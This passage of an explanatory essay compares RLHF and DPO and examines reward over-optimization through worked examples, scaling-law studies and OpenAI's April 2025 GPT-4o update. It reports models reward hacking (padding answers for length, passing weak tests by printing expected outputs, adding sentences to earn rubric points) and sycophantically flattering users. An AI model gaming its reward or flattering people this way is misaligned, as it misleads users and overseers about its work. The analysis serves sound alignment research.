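Gulcehre and Cevher describe minimizing this loss as maximum likelihood, which is a problem for Chung's argument. If maximum likelihood on comparisons can lead to the same policy as RLHF, the fault he found may lie in example answers and not in maximum likelihood. A defender could reply that DPO still learns a reward but stores it in the policy. The DPO paper's subtitle describes a language model as "secretly a reward model". That reply seems fair, but it supports only the use of a learned objective, and reinforcement learning would need some further advantage to justify it.

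Developers can also use the reward model without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, which Ahn calls a popular baseline, the language model generates several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Developers then use ordinary finetuning to train the language model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under ideal conditions. DPO normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and its loss depends only on how the two answers in each pair move relative to each other. If people compared only A with C, the loss would be the same if A fell to 0.25 and C fell to 0.029, leaving 0.72 for answers nobody had compared, which could include B or something much worse. If an RLHF policy drifted toward a strange new answer, the reward model would at least score it, though perhaps wrongly. Gulcehre and Cevher also warn that DPO can overfit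 when people always prefer the same answer, because the loss keeps falling as C's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyzes how RLHF and DPO compare when the reward model or the policy is too limited. If no setting of the reward model's parameters gives the right scores, RLHF can produce a poor policy while DPO still finds the best one. If only the policy is limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If both are limited, neither method is consistently better, but a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training can outperform both when the two models have matching limits. The paper also finds that DPO needs more data than RLHF to do equally well.

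The second case is closest to Chung's argument, since his objection to maximum likelihood is strongest when a model can't match good writers exactly. A rule for judging letters is also plausibly simpler than a rule for writing them, and if so, a separate reward model would be easier to get right.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) reports that DPO fits a fixed set of comparisons about as well as RLHF with PPO but generalizes less well to new cases. It also reports that PPO usually does better in the strongest production models, though it takes more skill to tune. These findings are modest evidence because they come from the paper's review of earlier work, not from a new head-to-head test. They do suggest that a small team with a fixed set of comparisons could reasonably choose DPO, while a laboratory that can keep sampling and scoring new answers has more reason to use PPO.

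## Reward hacking and later tests of Chung's argument

According to ChatTube, Chung called reward hacking a common failure of RLHF in the same talk in which he argued for the method. His example was answer length. If labelers tend to prefer longer answers, the policy learns to write them.

Even a slight preference for longer answers can be enough to cause reward hacking. Suppose that when one of two equally good answers is 100 words longer, labelers choose it 60 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If the reward model extends this pattern linearly, 300 extra words add about 1.22 to the reward. That exceeds the gap of 1 that corresponds to 73 percent of people preferring the better of two answers. The policy can then gain more by padding a mediocre letter from Santa than by writing a good one, even if no labeler ever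 compared two such letters.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

In the three-answer example, correct rewards cut the probability of the bad answer C from 30 percent to about 5. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives C a reward of 1.5, while A and B still get 1 and β is still 0.5. The formula for the optimum now multiplies C's starting probability by e³, or about 20.1, and multiplies A's and B's by 7.39 as before. C's probability rises from 30 percent to about 54. The average reward rises from 1.15 to 1.27, but the share of acceptable answers falls from 70 percent to 46.

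Developers would probably catch an error on an answer as common as C, because labelers would have compared it many times. An error on a rare answer is more dangerous. Suppose the reward model correctly scores C at 0 but gives 1.5 to a fourth answer, D, which is also bad. The starting model produces D once in a thousand attempts, and C's starting probability is now 0.299 so that the probabilities still sum to 1. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model.

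| Policy | Average reward | Share of acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 70% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.95 | 94% |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 1.01 | 98% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 1.09 | 83% |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 1.48 | 3% |

Early on, training mostly removes C, and users benefit. Later, D becomes dominant, but the reward model's average score rises throughout. A developer watching only that score would have no reason to stop at 0.2. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons wouldn't help much either, since D would hardly appear in them. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes this as a mismatch of objectives, because developers train a reward model to classify preferences accurately but need it to produce a good policy.

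Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Using human labelers would have required a huge number of judgments, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them. The policy's gold score rose at first, then fell.

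They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. Since d is the square root of the KL distance, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL distance of the peak. The curve for PPO has b·log d in place of b·d, so it bends down more slowly. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve drawn through points already seen.

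Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same KL distance. The KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

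Simple noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the model's errors were independent of quality, normally distributed and as variable as quality itself, half of any rise in the score would be a real gain in quality, and quality would never fall. Some of the errors must be worse than simple noise, perhaps like the one on D. The experiment is four years old, and its gold standard was a model that gave consistent verdicts, unlike human labelers.

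DPO has the same problem even though it needs no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits DPO-style methods when GPT-4's judgments stand in for true quality. The paper also tested a correction for answer length, which changed the balance between KL distance and win rate but didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse. Chung's example is easy to understand but probably not typical, because removing one known bias leaves the policy free to exploit others.

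### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a version of this problem in a released product. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings are the most likely cause, but they have not been shown to be the only one.

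Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the positive results. It began a full rollback on 28 April. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

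In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the reward models made mistakes about what the gold model preferred, and collecting more comparisons should reduce that kind of error. The thumbs-up signal, by contrast, may have measured users' immediate reactions quite accurately, but OpenAI wanted something else, such as advice that users would still be glad of a month later. More thumbs-up ratings would only have made GPT-4o better at earning them. The user tests couldn't reveal the problem either, because they measured much the same thing as the new reward.

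### One reward for people who disagree

Even an accurate measure of preferences has to combine the judgments of people who want different things. Lambert points out that a reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste to a single number, which also reflects the labeler's culture and the way the comparison was framed.

Suppose 60 percent of people want a brief answer to a medical question and 40 percent want a detailed one. The best-fitting reward gap is again about 0.41. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the brief answer 60 percent of the time, which matches the split in preferences. That share rises to 69 percent at β = 0.5 and about 98 percent at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the people who want a detailed answer almost never get one, even though nobody made a mistake and the reward model is as accurate as it can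 be.

The comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. The reward gap would be the same even if the 60 percent only mildly preferred brevity and the 40 percent needed the details to take a drug safely.

Lambert connects this to Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, which shows that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. A 2024 position paper he co-wrote argues that social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, should guide how developers combine human feedback. The theorem means that developers have to choose which fairness condition to give up, though it doesn't show that every compromise is equally bad. When they fit one reward to pooled comparisons, they make that choice without anyone discussing it. Developers could avoid some disagreements about style by letting users state what they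 want, but that wouldn't settle disagreements about what a model should refuse to do.

### Chung's case for studying it anyway

According to ChatTube, Chung acknowledged that reinforcement learning is difficult but still thought learned objectives could be the next paradigm. He explained his reasons more fully at Stanford in 2024, in his half of the session by Wei and Chung. He argued that AI research is driven by computing getting about ten times cheaper every five years. Methods with more built-in assumptions do better while computing is scarce, but they level off because the assumptions get in the way, and methods with fewer assumptions overtake them. He concluded that researchers should add the assumptions they need at their current scale and remove them later. He thought they rarely remove them because they can publish a paper for adding a clever structure but usually not for taking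 one out.

One of his examples came from Flan. His team spent 99 percent of its time on PaLM and three days on T5, yet T5 gained more from the finetuning. Chung hypothesized that this was because the academic tasks paired long inputs with short answers, since long answers are hard to grade. T5 uses separate parameters for input and output, which suits data where the two look very different. In a chat they look more alike, because each answer becomes part of the next input. If he is right, the difficulty of grading long answers shaped the training data in a way that favored T5's design.

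When a student asked which assumption researchers should drop next, Chung replied that model architecture was no longer limiting further scaling. "What's the bottleneck now is this learning objective," he said, and he thought this applied to pretraining too. He liked RLHF because a reward model is a learned objective with less structure than maximum likelihood. But he called RLHF "not really that scalable" and presented it mainly as evidence that a learned objective can work.

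The curves Gao and colleagues found look a lot like the curve for the more structured method on Chung's graph. Training against a reward model helps at first, then stops helping, and can later do harm. This training doesn't assume that each prompt has one correct answer, but it does assume that a model trained on a limited set of comparisons can predict the quality of any answer the policy might find. By Chung's standard, developers should expect to replace reward models eventually.

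### Rewards that a program can check

Later reasoning models were the first real test of Chung's forecast. OpenAI's o1 writes a long hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. Noam Brown reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning and that its performance consistently improved with more of that training. Chung helped build o1, and his own page lists him as a "foundational contributor" to both o1-preview and o1.

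DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, made the role of the reward easier to see. According to Vizuara AI's popular lecture *Build the Hunger, Not the Skill*, the reward for R1's reasoning depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the model gets no instruction about how to think. It still began writing longer chains of reasoning and rechecking its steps.

Suppose a policy attempts a mathematics problem ten times and gets it right twice. A verifiable reward gives each correct attempt 1 and each wrong attempt 0, so the average is 0.2. After subtracting that baseline, training raises the probability of each correct attempt with a weight of 0.8 and lowers the probability of each wrong one with a weight of 0.2. If one correct attempt used algebra and the other geometry, both get the same weight. Supervised finetuning on a single written solution would raise the probability of only that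 solution.

Chung's complaint about maximum likelihood applies even when a problem has one right answer, because there can be many good ways to reach it. Reinforcement learning moved to the center of training and let models find solutions that nobody had written down, which seems to be the strongest evidence in his favor.

The forecast about learned objectives was less accurate. R1's main gains came from an unlearned reward, a fixed rule that compares an answer with the correct one. A policy can train against such a rule for a long time without finding many errors to exploit. Some errors remain. For example, a program can pass a weak set of software tests by printing the expected outputs. But developers can add tests more easily than they can find every mistake in a reward model with billions of parameters.

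A 2025 ICML position paper, *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, goes further than Chung did. It proposes replacing next-token pretraining with reinforcement learning from scratch, starting on synthetic tasks. In its tests on obscure programming languages, language models had trouble transferring algorithms they seemed to know, which the paper attributes to the way pretraining mixes reasoning with knowledge. The result shows a weakness in current models, but models trained with other objectives might share it.

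### Judges for open-ended tasks

A checker for final answers cannot grade the letter from Santa. For such tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have another language model mark each answer against it. A rubric for the letter might give 4 points for telling the truth gently, 3 for using words a five-year-old knows and 1 for staying under 200 words. Many different letters could earn all 8 points, while one that met the first two criteria but was too long would earn 7, for a reward of 7/8, or 0.875.

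These criteria are written in plain language, unlike a reward model's parameters, so people can debate and change them. But the judge is still a learned model and can be wrong about what counts as gentle. A policy might also learn to earn the points just by adding a sentence that says how gently the letter is breaking the news.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far developers can trust learned reward models. They sampled 600 answers from a small language model for each of 1,000 prompts from a varied public collection that included code and mathematics. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard for true quality and used it to pick the better answer in up to 300,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those choices, and measured how much true quality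 improved when they optimized against the proxies.

Their theory says that the improvement can be at most

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL distance the policy may travel, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many random draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of the logarithm. With p = 0.01, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from about 2.9σ to 4.2σ. A hundred times as much data therefore buys less than one and a half times the improvement. The useful KL distance rises only from about 4.1 to 8.7, and going beyond it risks over-optimization.

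The theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others'. This is unrealistic because a reward model can learn from one kind letter what makes another letter kind. But a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the experiments. The team selected or reweighted answers and didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning, so the results may not apply exactly to training with rubrics. They still lend some support to Chung's remark that RLHF isn't very scalable, because human comparisons keep helping but each further improvement requires far more of them.

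Some evidence suggests that developers can get further than this on tasks without a simple check. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits OpenAI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly to general techniques for work that is hard to verify. Olympiad problems require proofs, so matching a final number isn't enough. But an investor's podcast page is weak evidence about a training method, and proofs, unlike poems, can still be judged right or wrong.

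### Assistants and automation

Diogo Almeida, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, argues in *What's next after RLHF?* (2026) that the problem with RLHF is its target, so better judges wouldn't fix it. He asks why models can solve open mathematics problems while customer service departments still need people to make decisions. He attributes this to RLHF training models to please a person who is taking part in the task. That suits an assistant, but not automation, where software runs with nobody watching.

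He expects that "no matter how wrong the models are, they will look right." Training favors confident answers because a reward model can easily detect and penalize expressions of doubt but often fails to detect that a confident answer is false.

A person reading a chat can sometimes compensate for this by checking, but unattended software has to rely on the model's stated confidence. Suppose a wrong refund costs a company $100 and having an employee review the case costs $20. The software should skip the review only when the model is more than 80 percent likely to be right. If the model's stated confidence is 95 percent but it is right only 70 percent of the time, the software will skip the review, and the company will save $20 but lose an average of $30 to wrong refunds. Users might well prefer the confident model in a side-by-side comparison.

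The evidence for his explanation is mixed. According to a write-up published with the talk, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on preferences makes false answers worse in general. But OpenAI's supervised models made things up even less often. Almeida also says that nearly all language models in use have gone through RLHF. If so, there are few models without RLHF to compare them with, and other causes could explain why companies hesitate to let them act alone.

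He doesn't see verifiable rewards as the solution either, since he describes them as aiming at pure correctness. He wants a third target, calibrated decision-making, in which a model's confidence matches how often it is right. His company, TypeSafe, is building a system around that idea, so he has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. The talk included no training method or results.

Almeida and Chung agree that the objective is now the bottleneck, but they disagree about how much of training it harms. Chung doubts maximum likelihood even for pretraining, while Almeida thinks pretraining works superbly and the damage comes afterwards, when developers draw out what the model knows. They also differ over Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton argues that general methods that use more computing eventually outperform the alternatives. Chung called it the "single most important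 piece of writing in AI". Almeida answered that data matters more than computing, and that choosing the right task matters far more than data.
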